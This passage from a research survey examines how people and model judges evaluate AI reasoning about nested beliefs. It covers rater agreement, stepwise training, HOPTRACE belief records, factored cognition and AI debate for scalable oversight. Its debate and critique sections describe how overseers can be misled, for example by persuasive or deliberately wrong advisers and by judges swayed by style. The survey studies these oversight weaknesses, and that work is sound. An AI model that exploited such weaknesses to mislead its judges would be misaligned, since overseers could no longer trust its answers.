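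The formula also assumes that the judge makes errors on the new answers at the same rate as on the test. Park and colleagues' readers reported far fewer missing steps than contradictions, so a rejection rate measured on contradictions would be too high for texts that leave out a layer of belief. Differences in error rates can also make one model look better than another when their answers are equally sound. Suppose two models each give 40% sound answers, but the judge rejects 70% of the first model's unsound answers and only 50% of the second's, because the second writes more fluently. The judge will then pass 50% of the first model's answers and 62% of the second's.

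### What recent studies measured

Four studies from 2026 report very different levels of agreement, partly because they asked people to do different things. *CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) had people score models' replies in negotiations and in conversations where one side tries to persuade the other. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated workplaces where model agents must share some facts and keep others secret. A model judge recorded who had told what to whom, and two co-authors checked its decisions.

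Saad and colleagues' texts came from a version of Avalon, a game in which two of the five players secretly work against the others. A model played an honest investigator and wrote down whom it suspected, why, and what it thought the suspects wanted it to believe. The fourth study, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), is about legal reasoning rather than theory of mind. Law students rated GPT-5.4's analyses of freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights, with the court's own reasoning for comparison.

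| Study | Judges | What they judged | Items | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 3 graduate students | Theory-of-mind quality of a reply, from 0 to 1 | 300 dialogues | Kappa 0.72 |
| YS and colleagues | 2 co-authors | Whether each decision by a model judge was correct | 30 transcripts | 95.8% |
| Saad and colleagues | 2 annotators who did not know the hidden roles | Which of two reasoning texts was better | 100 pairs | 97%, kappa 0.94 |
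| Raina and colleagues | 3 law students | Whether a required step was present | 60 analyses, 4 steps each | 97%, kappa 0.14 |
| Raina and colleagues | The same students | How comprehensive the step was, from 1 to 5 | 60 analyses, 4 steps each | 87% within one point, alpha 0.09 |

The 0.72 for theory-of-mind quality may partly reflect agreement about wording, since two annotators who looked mainly for certain phrases would often agree. The annotators had half an hour of training and a description of what earned each score. A reply could get the top score if it was accurate and used explicit phrases such as "You believe that", and 0.8 if it only implied what the other person thought. A reply with no psychological phrasing scored 0. On a strict reading, an agent who offered firewood to a partner who needed it, without using such phrasing, would score 0, although the offer is a sensible use of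 theory of mind.

The same instructions also penalised invented details, such as a son's asthma that nobody had mentioned, and readers can check for those. Some of the models' mistakes were also obvious, such as a reply that recommended electric guitars in a conversation about wooden and electric violins.

The co-authors' 95.8% agreement on the workplace simulations is not corrected for chance. They judged 94.7% of the model judge's decisions to be correct. If each of them approved about that share, they would have agreed 90% of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.58. They were also checking decisions the model judge had already made, which may have made them both more likely to accept the same ones. The 94.7% measures the model judge's accuracy only if the co-authors' verdicts were right.

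In the Avalon study, each player's true role was on record, but the annotators didn't have to identify it. Saad and colleagues asked them to rate the reasoning instead of its conclusion, because the public record of a game usually fits several guilty pairs. This is fair to an investigator with little evidence, whose early suspicion can be reasonable but wrong. The texts named exactly the right two players in only 38.4% of all 250 games after the first round, compared with 93.2% at the end of the game. But because the annotators rated only the reasoning, a kappa of 0.94 shows only that they preferred the same texts, and doesn't show whether they would have identified the deceivers themselves.

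One of the four criteria in that study, "gated depth reasoning", required a text to give a first-order belief for every player and second-order beliefs only for the strongest suspects. Every judge passed all 200 texts. This result shows that the texts followed the template, but not that the second-order beliefs were right or that the investigator used them to reach its verdict.

The law students' ratings had an alpha of only 0.09, despite 87% agreement within one point. Raina and colleagues attribute the low alpha to the narrow range of scores, since most steps got a 4 or a 5 and chance agreement was already high. That explains the low alpha but doesn't show that the ratings are reliable. Three students who tossed coins to choose between 4 and 5 would always be within one point of one another. If the scores barely separate better steps from worse ones, alpha should be low.

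GPT-5.4 had worked under three sets of instructions, and all three students' average scores put the sets in the same order, with the step-by-step guide written by a legal expert first. Their scores may therefore be good enough to compare sets of instructions over many cases, even though a single score is weak evidence about a single analysis.

### Narrow questions and overall impressions

Raters tend to agree more on narrow factual questions because these leave less to decide. Two careful readers only need to find the same message to determine whether an agent in human resources told the whole company that a particular employee was on protected leave. Rating how comprehensive a legal analysis is requires them to decide which omissions matter, whether a good paragraph makes up for a thin one, and what separates a 4 from a 5. The law students gave identical answers 97% of the time on whether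 a step was present, but their ratings of how comprehensive it was sometimes differed by more than a point.

Their kappa on the narrow question was still only 0.14, because nearly every step was present. How much the items differ can affect agreement as much as how narrow the question is. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) examines the psychological depth of short stories, meaning qualities such as authenticity, empathy and emotional effect rather than the number of reasoning steps. Earlier researchers had used the same scale on stories that differed greatly in quality, and alpha was about 0.72. In the new study, seven students of English and psychology compared 60 pairs of recent models' stories, which were much closer in quality. Alpha fell to 0.07, and two readers made the same choice 53.8% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

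An agreement figure for one set of answers therefore may not hold for another. Judges who agree about a large model's replies and a small model's mistakes may not agree about two large models. The 0.72 agreement on theory-of-mind quality might also be lower for answers closer in quality, because the average scores of the methods compared there ranged from 0.14 to 0.57 in the negotiations.

Readers can disagree about stories without any of them being wrong. One reader preferred the reasoning model's story in 80% of pairs and another in 37%, and they may have wanted different things from fiction. But depth of reasoning about beliefs, such as whether a text works out what Ben thinks Carol thinks, is a matter of fact, so when two judges disagree about it, at least one has made a mistake.

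Researchers can also ask narrow questions about nested beliefs. A judge could answer "Does the text give the right location for where Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is?" by checking the story, while "How deep is this reasoning, from 1 to 5?" invites a general impression. But a narrow question risks becoming a check on format, as the depth criterion did in the Avalon study.

### Comparing model judges with people

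Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers often compare a model judge with people on a small sample and then use it to rate everything else. This can fail, as it did in the story study. The researchers chose their model judge because its scores correlated at 0.646 with earlier human ratings. On the new pairs, the judge gave the reasoning model's story the higher overall score 59 times out of 60, but human readers picked that model's story as better overall in 55% of their votes.

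The researchers describe the readers as "at chance", which fits the readers' agreement with one another better than their preferences. They chose GPT-5 over GPT-4o in 60% to 63% of votes, depending on GPT-5's reasoning effort, and both results are statistically distinguishable from 50%. They chose DeepSeek-R1 over DeepSeek-V3, the same company's model without the reasoning training, in only 43% of votes. For this comparison too, the model judge favoured the reasoning model, in 19 of the 20 pairs.

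The 59 wins somewhat exaggerate the judge's preference, because a small but steady difference in scores is enough to win nearly every pair. But the preference does seem to follow style. Stories with shorter sentences scored higher for engagement (a correlation of −0.70), and the reasoning models wrote shorter sentences. Checking the judge against other model judges would not have exposed the problem, because all five configurations the researchers tried leaned the same way.

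Raina and colleagues found a similar pattern in the legal analyses. Three model judges agreed with one another far more than the students did (an alpha of 0.41 against 0.09 on comprehensiveness), but their scores correlated only weakly with the students' average (correlations of 0.16 to 0.33). The researchers conclude that the model judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for people.

The students' disagreement weakens that conclusion. If an alpha of 0.09 is roughly the reliability of one student's scores, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23. Even perfectly accurate scores would then correlate with that average at only about 0.48, the square root of 0.23, so GPT-5.5's 0.33 looks less poor. The weak correlations may come from the model judges, the students, or both. The study is also weak evidence that good reasoning and correct predictions are unrelated. The correlation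 between the two was 0.08, but noisy ratings would hide a moderate one.

Human raters agreed much more closely in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026). Nine people scored 300 answers by a very small model, and the average correlation between two people's scores was 0.967. Two model judges, which scored every answer three times, were consistent but agreed poorly with people. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92%, but their scores correlated with the human average at only 0.28 and 0.34. LLaMA also scored too high by 23 points out of 100. Both judges are small, old models, so these figures are weak evidence about what current ones can do.

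Two model judges can also disagree about which method is better. In CoSToM's negotiations, the human annotators and GPT-5.1 both ranked one of six methods built on Qwen2.5-7B last for coherence, while Llama-3.3-70B ranked it second. A researcher who used only Llama as the judge would have reported that this method improved coherence.

The Avalon study had the closest agreement between people and a model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same text as one annotator in 96 of 100 pairs and as the other in 97. Unlike the annotators, the model was given the hidden roles, and it was told to break ties in favour of the text closer to the truth. Saad and colleagues argue that if this had led it to favour correct conclusions over sound reasoning, agreement would have dropped on the tied pairs. It did not drop, as the model matched one annotator on 77 of the 79 tied pairs and the other on 78. This is reassuring,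 although knowing the roles would have made no difference when both texts suspected the same players.

For questions about nested beliefs, close agreement with human raters would be weak evidence that a model judge is accurate, because both may accept answers that follow only part of the chain of beliefs. A set of answers with known flaws would be a better test of both.

### Catching lies in strategic games

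Detecting lies is one of the few strategic skills for which researchers can measure human accuracy directly. Denis Peskov and colleagues did this in *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), using Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances and often break them. For each of 17,289 messages, the sender recorded whether they were telling the truth and the recipient recorded whether they believed the message.

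About one message in 20 was a lie. A recipient who believed every message would have been right about 95% of the time without catching a single lie, so overall accuracy is nearly useless here, and missed lies have to be counted separately from truthful messages mistaken for lies. The recipients missed most of the lies. A computer model that used the conversation and which player was stronger predicted lies nearly as well as the recipients did.

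These judges had advantages that someone grading a language model lacks. They knew the game, had dealt with the same people for many turns, and stood to lose by trusting the wrong ally. But the senders were trying to fool them, and a message that looks truthful may contain no clue that it's a lie, so a poor record at catching liars doesn't mean people would be equally poor at checking a written argument.

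Later work on Avalon has focused on whether models can find the deceivers. Saad and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and tested them on 20 games that people had played. Depending on the training, the models named both hidden opponents and nobody else in 20% to 47% of the games. Picking two of the other five players at random would succeed in 10%. The untrained model succeeded in 20% or 40%, depending on the prompt, so it is uncertain whether training improves the final verdict. These figures don't show how well people would do.

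Detecting lies is also different from measuring depth of reasoning, and none of these studies gave human judges model reasoning whose depth was known in advance. Such a test seems feasible because the certified questions in You et al. come with story plans that determine the belief at every layer. A researcher could write some texts that work through all four layers of a question and others that reach the same answer but skip one. The test would measure the two rates that the correction formula needs, which are the share of complete texts that judges pass and the share of incomplete texts that they reject.

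## Does splitting the problem or using a solver help?

The closest evidence on whether help would improve judges' performance comes from people who answered nested-belief questions themselves. In Wilson and colleagues' second study, a combination of money, encouragement and a taught method raised accuracy on five-level questions from 15% to 45%.

They recruited 74 people in the United Kingdom and, after exclusions like those in the first study, had 30 in each of two groups. Everyone read the story of Peter's drawing and another about trainee chefs who keep moving a rival's prawn cocktail, and could reread both while answering. One group went straight to the level-5 questions. The other group got several kinds of help:

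- £10 on top of the £3 fee if they answered every question correctly
- a warning that the questions were hard, with advice to be methodical, take their time and use pen and paper
- a simpler practice story with questions at levels one and two
- a series of five questions on each story, which built up to the level-5 question

The series taught the method. It began with the last person in the chain and added one person at a time to the front, as in the prawn cocktail story:

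| Level | Whose thoughts | Answer | Event behind the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Michael | Storage room | Michael tells Yasmin to put it there |
| 2 | Nik, Michael | Bin | Nik tells Yasmin to bin it while Michael listens |
| 3 | Rachel, Nik, Michael | Heated worktop | A waiter moves it in front of all three |
| 4 | Yasmin, Rachel, Nik, Michael | Fridge | Nik tells Yasmin that the three of them saw her put it there |
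| 5 | Jerome, Yasmin, Rachel, Nik, Michael | Counter | Jerome leaves it there before Yasmin takes it |

No answer in this series leads directly to the next. A reader who knows that Michael thinks of the storage room can't infer from this that Nik thinks Michael thinks of the bin. At each level, the reader has to go back to the story and find a different event. The earlier questions probably help by making the reader work out who was present when, and by showing that each added name can change the answer.

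The 45% combines very different results from the two stories. With help, 19 of the 30 people answered the level-5 question about the drawing correctly, compared with 7 without it. On the prawn cocktail story, 8 answered correctly with help and 2 without, and it would have taken 9 to beat chance. Most people who had help got both stories right at levels 1 and 2, but not at any higher level.

The study can't show which kind of help mattered, because one group got every kind and the other got none. A $4 bonus had made no difference in the first study, which is weak evidence that something other than money helped, although £10 is a much bigger incentive. The helped group averaged 17 minutes on the task and the other group under seven, but the helped group also had to answer 15 questions instead of four.

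The series may also have made the last question easier to guess. All five questions on a story shared the same seven options, and each had a different correct answer. Wilson and colleagues didn't tell participants that no answer repeated, but someone who suspected it and had got the first four right would have had only three options left. Guessing among three would produce about 10 correct answers out of 30, which could explain the result on the prawn cocktail but probably not the 19 correct answers on the drawing.

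A judge could write out such a series before grading a model's answer, but a judge who did as well as the helped group would have the wrong answer in mind more than half the time.

### Training in turn-taking games

Experiments with turn-taking games tested the kinds of help separately, though only for second-order reasoning. In a game that the psychologists Hedden and Zhang introduced in 2002, the player starts in cell A and either stops there or moves on to B. The opponent then stops at B or moves on to C, where the player chooses between C and D. Both sides are paid according to the cell where the game ends, and each wants as many points as possible for itself. For example:

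| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's points | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Opponent's points | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

A player who thinks only about what the opponent wants will expect the opponent to head for C, where the opponent gets 4 points, and will take the safe 3 points at A. But the opponent can see that the player would go from C to D, which would leave the opponent with 2. The opponent will stop at B instead, so the player should move to B and collect 4.

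Hedden and Zhang's participants reasoned this way in about 25% of games at first and about 65% by the end. They had practised on games in which the final choice made no difference to the opponent, so shallower reasoning always worked. In *I Do Know What You Think I Think*, Meijering, van Rijn and colleagues suspected that this practice had taught people to reason that way out of habit.

In 2011, they gave some of their 95 psychology students the same kind of practice and the others stepwise training, which started with one-decision games and then added a second and a third decision, with payoffs that made each added decision matter. All the students then played 64 test games. During the first 32, about half the students also had to predict the opponent's move before making their own.

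| | With this help | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise training | 89.8% | 80.0% |
| Predicting the opponent's move first | 88.7% | 81.1% |

Students who had both kinds of help chose the correct move 92% of the time. This isn't directly comparable with Hedden and Zhang's 65%, which mainly concerns predictions. Students with the old style of practice scored 80%, so stepwise training can't explain the whole gap between 65% and 92%.

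Verbrugge, Meijering and colleagues (2018), in *Stepwise training supports strategic second-order theory of mind in turn-taking games*, describe nearly the same experiment with 93 students. Stepwise training helped again. Predicting first helped mostly while students had to do it, and the advantage largely disappeared in the last 32 games. A version of the game designed to be more intuitive, in which a marble rolls past trapdoors, had no clear effect on accuracy, although several students said they found it insightful. The two papers share several authors and most of their design, and may describe some of the same students, so they are weaker evidence than two independent experiments would be.

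People may learn deeper reasoning by playing against opponents who use it. In *Training the use of theory of mind using artificial agents*, people applied up to fourth-order reasoning, and scored higher as a result, when they knew that their computer opponents used second- or third-order theory of mind. However, Wilson and colleagues point out that repeated play can make reasoning look deeper than it is, as when guesses fall in a repeated beauty contest.

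### What a solver can check

A computer can solve the four-cell game by backward induction. It starts with the last decision, replaces it with the payoffs that a rational player would choose there, and repeats this until it reaches the first decision. A judge can use the result to see whether a move was best and how many points a worse one would lose. The judge can also check claims in a model's reasoning text, such as "the opponent will stop at B", without working them out.

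The solver's evaluation of a move depends on how it models the opponent. If the opponent in the example stops at B with probability p, moving on earns the player 4p + 2(1 − p) points on average, which is more than the 3 points from stopping at A only if p is above one half. A solver that models the opponent as rational will mark stopping at A as a mistake, but it's the right choice for a player who thinks this opponent will probably blunder.

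A correct move can also follow from a wrong prediction. When Verbrugge and colleagues asked students for both, the move didn't fit the prediction in 191 of 1,504 games. Some students predicted the opponent's move correctly and then made the wrong move, while others predicted wrongly and still moved correctly. In 122 of these games, the student stopped at A, perhaps because they didn't fully trust their prediction and preferred a guaranteed 3 points. A judge who only checked moves against the solver's answer would have given full credit to students who moved correctly after a wrong prediction.

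Players can also learn which move is correct without reasoning about the opponent. In experiments by Goodie, Doshi and Young, people chose correctly over 90% of the time when one player's gain was the other's loss. Verbrugge and colleagues object that all 40 critical games in these experiments ranked the four payoffs in the same order, so people may have noticed after a few rounds that the same move was always right. A judge testing a model should therefore vary the payoffs enough that each game needs its own solution.

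A judge should not expect a sound explanation to follow the solver's order. Eye-tracking in a related experiment suggested that people mostly start with the first decision, look ahead, and go back only when they realise they may have missed a better outcome. A model's explanation might follow the same order and still be valid.

A game as large as chess can't be solved completely, so a chess engine searches a limited number of moves ahead and estimates the value of the positions it reaches. It judges moves far better than nearly any person can, but its evaluation of most positions isn't a proof.

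### Turning a story into records

A story can go through something like a solver too, once someone has turned it into a form a program can search. HOPTRACE, a method by You and colleagues, does this in two stages. A language model reads the story once and writes perspective records, each stating what happened, who observed it, and who knew that they observed it. An ordinary program then answers questions from the records:

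1. It splits the question into the same prefixes that determine its effective order.
2. For each prefix, it goes through the records from the latest to the earliest and stops at the first one that supports it.
3. It answers with the location in the record it found for the full chain, and lists the records it found for the shorter prefixes so that a judge can inspect them.

The same rule determines effective order and whether a record supports a prefix. It depends on who knew that others had observed the event. People who watch something together all know that the others saw it. Someone who watches them unnoticed knows that they saw it, but they don't know about the watcher.

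A judge can do all of this by hand for a short story like this one. Amy, Ben and Carol put a cake in the fridge, and Carol leaves. Amy and Ben move it to the pantry. Carol sees this through the window, but they don't notice her, and she walks away. Amy and Ben then move the cake to the oven, and Ben goes home. Amy moves it to the cupboard.

| Record | Cake's location | Who observed it | What they knew about one another |
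|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fridge | Amy, Ben, Carol | All three knew that the others saw |
| 2 | Pantry | Amy, Ben | Each knew that the other saw |
| 3 | Pantry | Carol | She knew that Amy and Ben saw, but they didn't know about her |
| 4 | Oven | Amy, Ben | Each knew that the other saw |
| 5 | Cupboard | Amy | She was alone |

To find out where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is, the judge starts from the bottom of the table for each prefix:

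| Prefix | Latest record that supports it | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Amy | 5 | Cupboard |
| Amy, Ben | 4 | Oven |
| Amy, Ben, Carol | 1 | Fridge |

The answer is the fridge. Record 3 doesn't count, because neither Amy nor Ben knows that Carol was at the window. If the question is reversed, to where Carol thinks Ben thinks Amy thinks the cake is, record 3 counts and the answer is the pantry.

The judge has to go back to the bottom of the table for every prefix. Suppose the judge instead traces the chain back through each person's own beliefs. Amy last learned something at record 5, Ben's last update before that was record 4, and Carol's last update before that was record 3. This gives "pantry", which is wrong because it assumes Ben knew about Carol's secret look.

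The records can also handle someone who only appears to have observed an event. If Ben was looking at his phone during the move to the oven and Amy thought he was watching, record 4 would list him as a presumed observer. The record could still be used to work out what Amy thinks Ben thinks, but not what Ben himself thinks.

### How well the records work

You et al. compared HOPTRACE with step-by-step prompting and with two methods that call the model many times per story. The scores are averages for four current models, run without extended thinking, on the certified questions in the HOPTOM stories.

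| Order | Best other method | HOPTRACE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.3% | 91.8% |
| 2 | 67.5% | 67.0% |
| 3 | 49.8% | 72.8% |
| 4 | 48.3% | 70.3% |
| 5 | 42.5% | 81.0% |

The records made little difference at first and second order but helped a lot from third order on. HOPTRACE also did better at fifth order than at fourth, which would be odd if each extra name added another chance of error. One likely reason is that the program can look up a five-name chain as easily as a two-name chain. Another may be that the answers to the deepest questions come from early events, which may be simpler to record. With extended thinking, HOPTRACE scored 83.2% at fourth order and 85.8% at fifth, still well above the scores of the same models answering directly.

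To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers changed one at a time:

| Change | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Record who observed each event, but not who knew about whom | 23.5 points |
| Trace the chain back through each person's own beliefs | 39.9 points |
| Have the language model search the records instead of the program | 20.4 points |

The remaining errors seem to come from the records. On 90 questions based on the ten original story plans, the program scored 73.1% with records written by the models and 100% with correct ones. The perfect score is partly a result of the test's design, because the researchers used the same kind of records and the same rule to create the questions. But it does show that the program applied the rule correctly, so its mistakes on these questions came from the models' records. The small model Qwen3-32B often left out who had secretly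 observed whom, and it scored only 38.7% across the full benchmark.

You et al. say it is still an open question whether such records help people. The closest hint is the last change in the table. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well when they searched the records themselves, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash fell to 29.2% and 34.4%. So having the records is not enough for every model, and some people might also apply the rule badly. A judge could avoid this problem by writing the records and leaving the search to a program.

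The judge would still have to get the records right. Many are easy to check, since about half of those written by the two open-weight models drew on a single paragraph of the story. A missing record is harder to spot, because the search would still run without showing an error and might return the wrong answer. Two judges could reduce this risk by writing their records separately and comparing them. Any difference would lead them to a particular event in the story.

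### How errors accumulate

A judge who checks a written argument link by link has several chances to make a mistake. If each of five links has a 90% chance of a correct verdict and the errors are independent, the chance that all five verdicts are correct is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

To get all five right 90% of the time, the judge would need to be about 98% accurate on each link.

Errors on different links often aren't independent. A judge who wrongly believes that Carol was still in the kitchen may misjudge every link that mentions her. The mistakes are then concentrated in fewer arguments, so more arguments have none. If a judge who is right on 90% of links always got all five right or all five wrong, all five verdicts would be correct 90% of the time.

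The 59% is also a demanding standard, because a judge usually has to decide only whether the whole argument is sound. Suppose the judge rejects an argument if any link looks wrong. If errors are independent, a sound five-link argument passes 59% of the time. An argument with one faulty link passes only if the judge misses the fault and approves the other four links, which happens about 7% of the time (0.1 × 0.9⁴). This rule lets through few faulty arguments but rejects many sound ones, and it rejects a larger share of sound arguments as they get longer.

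If three judges check each link and the majority decides, the accuracy per link rises from 90% to 97%, and the chance that all five verdicts are right rises to 87%. This works only if the judges don't tend to make the same mistakes.

### One judge for each step

The research organisation Ought tested a more extreme way of splitting the work, in which no judge sees the whole argument. The test was part of research on factored cognition, the idea that a group of people might be able to do a complex task when each person sees only a small part of it.

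In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) used claims about film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, for example that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and backed those with short quotes. A second expert added quotes that counted against each step.

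Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. For example, one judge might see a smaller claim with its quotes, while another assumed all the smaller claims were true and judged whether the main claim followed. At least four people judged each step. The main claim passed only if every step passed.

| What the judges saw between them | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
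|---|---|---|---|
| The main claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The main claim and quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The main claim, smaller claims and quotes | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The judges accepted almost no false claims but rejected more than half of the true ones, roughly as we would expect from the arithmetic for link-by-link checking. Judges who rejected every claim would have been right about half the time, so 69% accuracy is modest.

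Even that figure is on the high side, because Ought chose how to combine the judges' estimates after seeing the data and picked the settings separately for each row. Other settings gave accuracies of 55%, 59% and 67% for the fullest arguments. The judges disagreed widely about the same step, so the result depended heavily on how much weight the most sceptical judges got. Ought also doesn't say that adding the smaller claims made a real difference, and some judges in that condition saw slightly more text.

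With one fixed setting, the method accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases judges had failed to notice that key evidence was missing. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting claims established that the reviewer stressed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic view of history, not its political statement, and the supporting claims left this out. The second expert couldn't point out the omission because the rules allowed only quotes as rebuttals.

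Short extracts also lost context that the whole review provided. A false claim that a film was about high-school activists looked plausible beside quotes that called the activists "kids" and "brats". The full review made clear that they were older, but no short quote from it did.

Judges using this method would probably disagree less on an argument about nested beliefs, because whether Ben saw the cake go into the oven is a clearer question than whether a review implies approval. But a judge who sees only the paragraph about the oven can't know that Carol was at the window two paragraphs earlier.

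## Do debate and critique by other models help the judge?

A judge who has missed Carol at the window needs help from someone who has a reason to mention her. Debate gives that job to a second model, which wins by exposing what the first got wrong or left out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way to train models on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. The simplest version goes as follows:

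1. Two models see the same question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge reads the statements and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
4. That model wins and the other loses.

The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If this is true, a model does best by being honest, because its opponent would expose a false statement. The judge also doesn't have to examine every argument, because each model attacks the weakest point in the other's case, the other replies on that point, and the dispute narrows to something the judge can check.

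Irving and colleagues give an example in which a model states how many primes there are below about a million and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent says which. The model then splits that half in the same way. After 20 rounds, the models disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. With perfect debaters, a judge could in theory also find out which side should win a game of Go with a limited number of turns, even though the answer depends on every possible reply to every move.

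### A disputed fourth-order belief

Debate could narrow a dispute about nested beliefs in the same way. Suppose Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan put a cake in the fridge, and Dan leaves. The others move it to the pantry while Dan watches through the window. Carol notices him and waves, but Ben is kneeling at the pantry with his back to them both. Amy can see all three. Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?

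One model answers "fridge" and the other "pantry". For "pantry" to be right, four things must be true:

| Required for "pantry" | Position of the model defending "fridge" |
|---|---|
| Dan saw the cake go into the pantry | Accepts |
| Carol knew that Dan saw | Accepts |
| Ben knew that Carol knew | Disputes |
| Amy knew that Ben knew | Disputes, because Ben did not know |

The judge only has to check whether Ben saw Carol wave. He didn't, so he still expects Carol to think that Dan believes the cake is in the fridge. Amy knows that Ben had his back turned, so "fridge" is the correct answer. If someone had told Ben about the wave later in the story, the model defending "pantry" would have had a reason to quote that sentence, and the judge would not have had to search for it.

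The judge still relies on the models for everything they agree about. If both had missed Dan at the window, neither would have prompted the judge to look for him. If both answers are wrong, the judge only picks the better-defended one. Winning the debate is also weak evidence of how deeply a model reasoned when it first answered, because it may have worked out Ben's beliefs only after its opponent challenged it.

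### Debates with human judges

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people debate for one or two turns about a text that the judge could not read, and the judges did not become significantly more accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that judges were more accurate after a debate between people than after consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be right or wrong and the judge asks questions. That study found no benefit when language models debated, but *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found one.

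The judges in this study chose between the right answer and a tempting wrong one to hard questions about science fiction stories they could not read. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which could read the story, debated for three rounds. A program marked the quotations that matched the story exactly, and judges were told to trust only those. The judges read the whole debate, whereas in Irving's stricter version of debate they would only have to settle one part of it.

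People chose correctly 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, 78% with one adviser model, and 88% after a debate between two models. The adviser helped even though it argued for the wrong answer half the time. Both formats had the same total word limit, so the debates' advantage did not come from more text. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who only read the transcript. Judges who chose wrongly after a debate usually did so because the model defending the right answer had argued poorly, often by picking the wrong quotations.

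In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. With debate, human judges were right 70.1% of the time.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can correct people's false beliefs. They used ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In each group, about half the participants started with the wrong general view of their subject. Participants chose between two specific statements, read what Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about them, and chose again.

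| What participants read | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange with one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% |

The paper emphasises the 16-point gain in the second row, the only statistically significant change in the table. Some of that gain may be luck. The group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so guessing the second time would have raised its score by about nine points on average. The percentages imply that 53 of its 92 members were right after the debate, which is not clearly better than chance. Across all three groups that read a debate, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, which is probably a fairer estimate of the benefit. With more than 300 people in these groups, the final figure is clearly above chance.

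Talking to other people after the debate did not help, but participants were correct more often when they were confident. In the second and third groups combined, 61.3% of all judgements were correct, compared with 74% of those made with a reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

### Information the judge lacked

In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, a debate could help simply by giving the judge the right quotations. People who can read the stories answer about 89% of such questions correctly, so the debates made judges roughly as accurate as if they had read the story. The small experiment in Irving and colleagues' original paper also hid information from its judge, an image classifier that saw only the pixels two competing programs revealed. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

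In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared debate with a single adviser on nine tasks, some with hidden information and some without. Judges were more accurate with debate on all nine, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the single adviser was easy to beat because it argued for the wrong answer half the time. All the judges were language models, so the results may not apply to human judges.

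Model judges that answered the questions without help are a harder baseline for debate. Debate beat them when the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, but it did not beat model judges that read the article themselves. On most of the other tasks, which included mathematics and logic, the debaters and the judge had the same material, and debate helped little or not at all.

Carro and colleagues also tested model judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Elasky and colleagues that, without hidden information, debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Carro's debaters had no hidden information, but they probably met that condition with the human judges because they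 knew much more about subjects like mirror life.

None of these experiments tested judges on nested beliefs. Someone grading an answer about Amy and Ben normally has the whole story, and the difficulty is working through it. This most resembles Kenton's tasks without a hidden article, where debate helped least. Human judges might gain more than Kenton's model judges did, because a person who loses track of who saw what could benefit a lot from being pointed to the right sentence.

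### Judging a critique of a critique

Debate assigns each model a side, whereas in recursive critique each stage comments on the one before, and the judge assesses only the latest comments. Suppose a model answers "pantry" to the question about Dan, and a critic objects that Ben never saw Carol wave. A critique of that critique might confirm that Ben had his back turned. The judge then decides whether this last comment is right, which could be easier than answering the question from scratch. The judge can also reject every comment and give a different answer.

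*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether critiques help a judge, using 32 graduates and multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams. Participants first judged other people's work. On school mathematics questions, they got 66% right on their own, 83% after reading two other people's answers, and 91% after also reading two critiques of those answers.

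Someone at the last stage draws on four other people's work, so part of the gain comes from having more people involved. A majority vote among five people who answered separately scored 82%, so the critiques account for the remaining nine points. On the four other kinds of question, the advantage over a majority vote was 1.6 to 5.1 points, or about one to three questions out of 64.

The participants then judged the work of two older open-weight models on harder questions, where the models did better than they did.

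| Accuracy | Maths, Qwen2.5-7B | Maths, Qwen2.5-72B | English, Qwen2.5-7B | English, Qwen2.5-72B |
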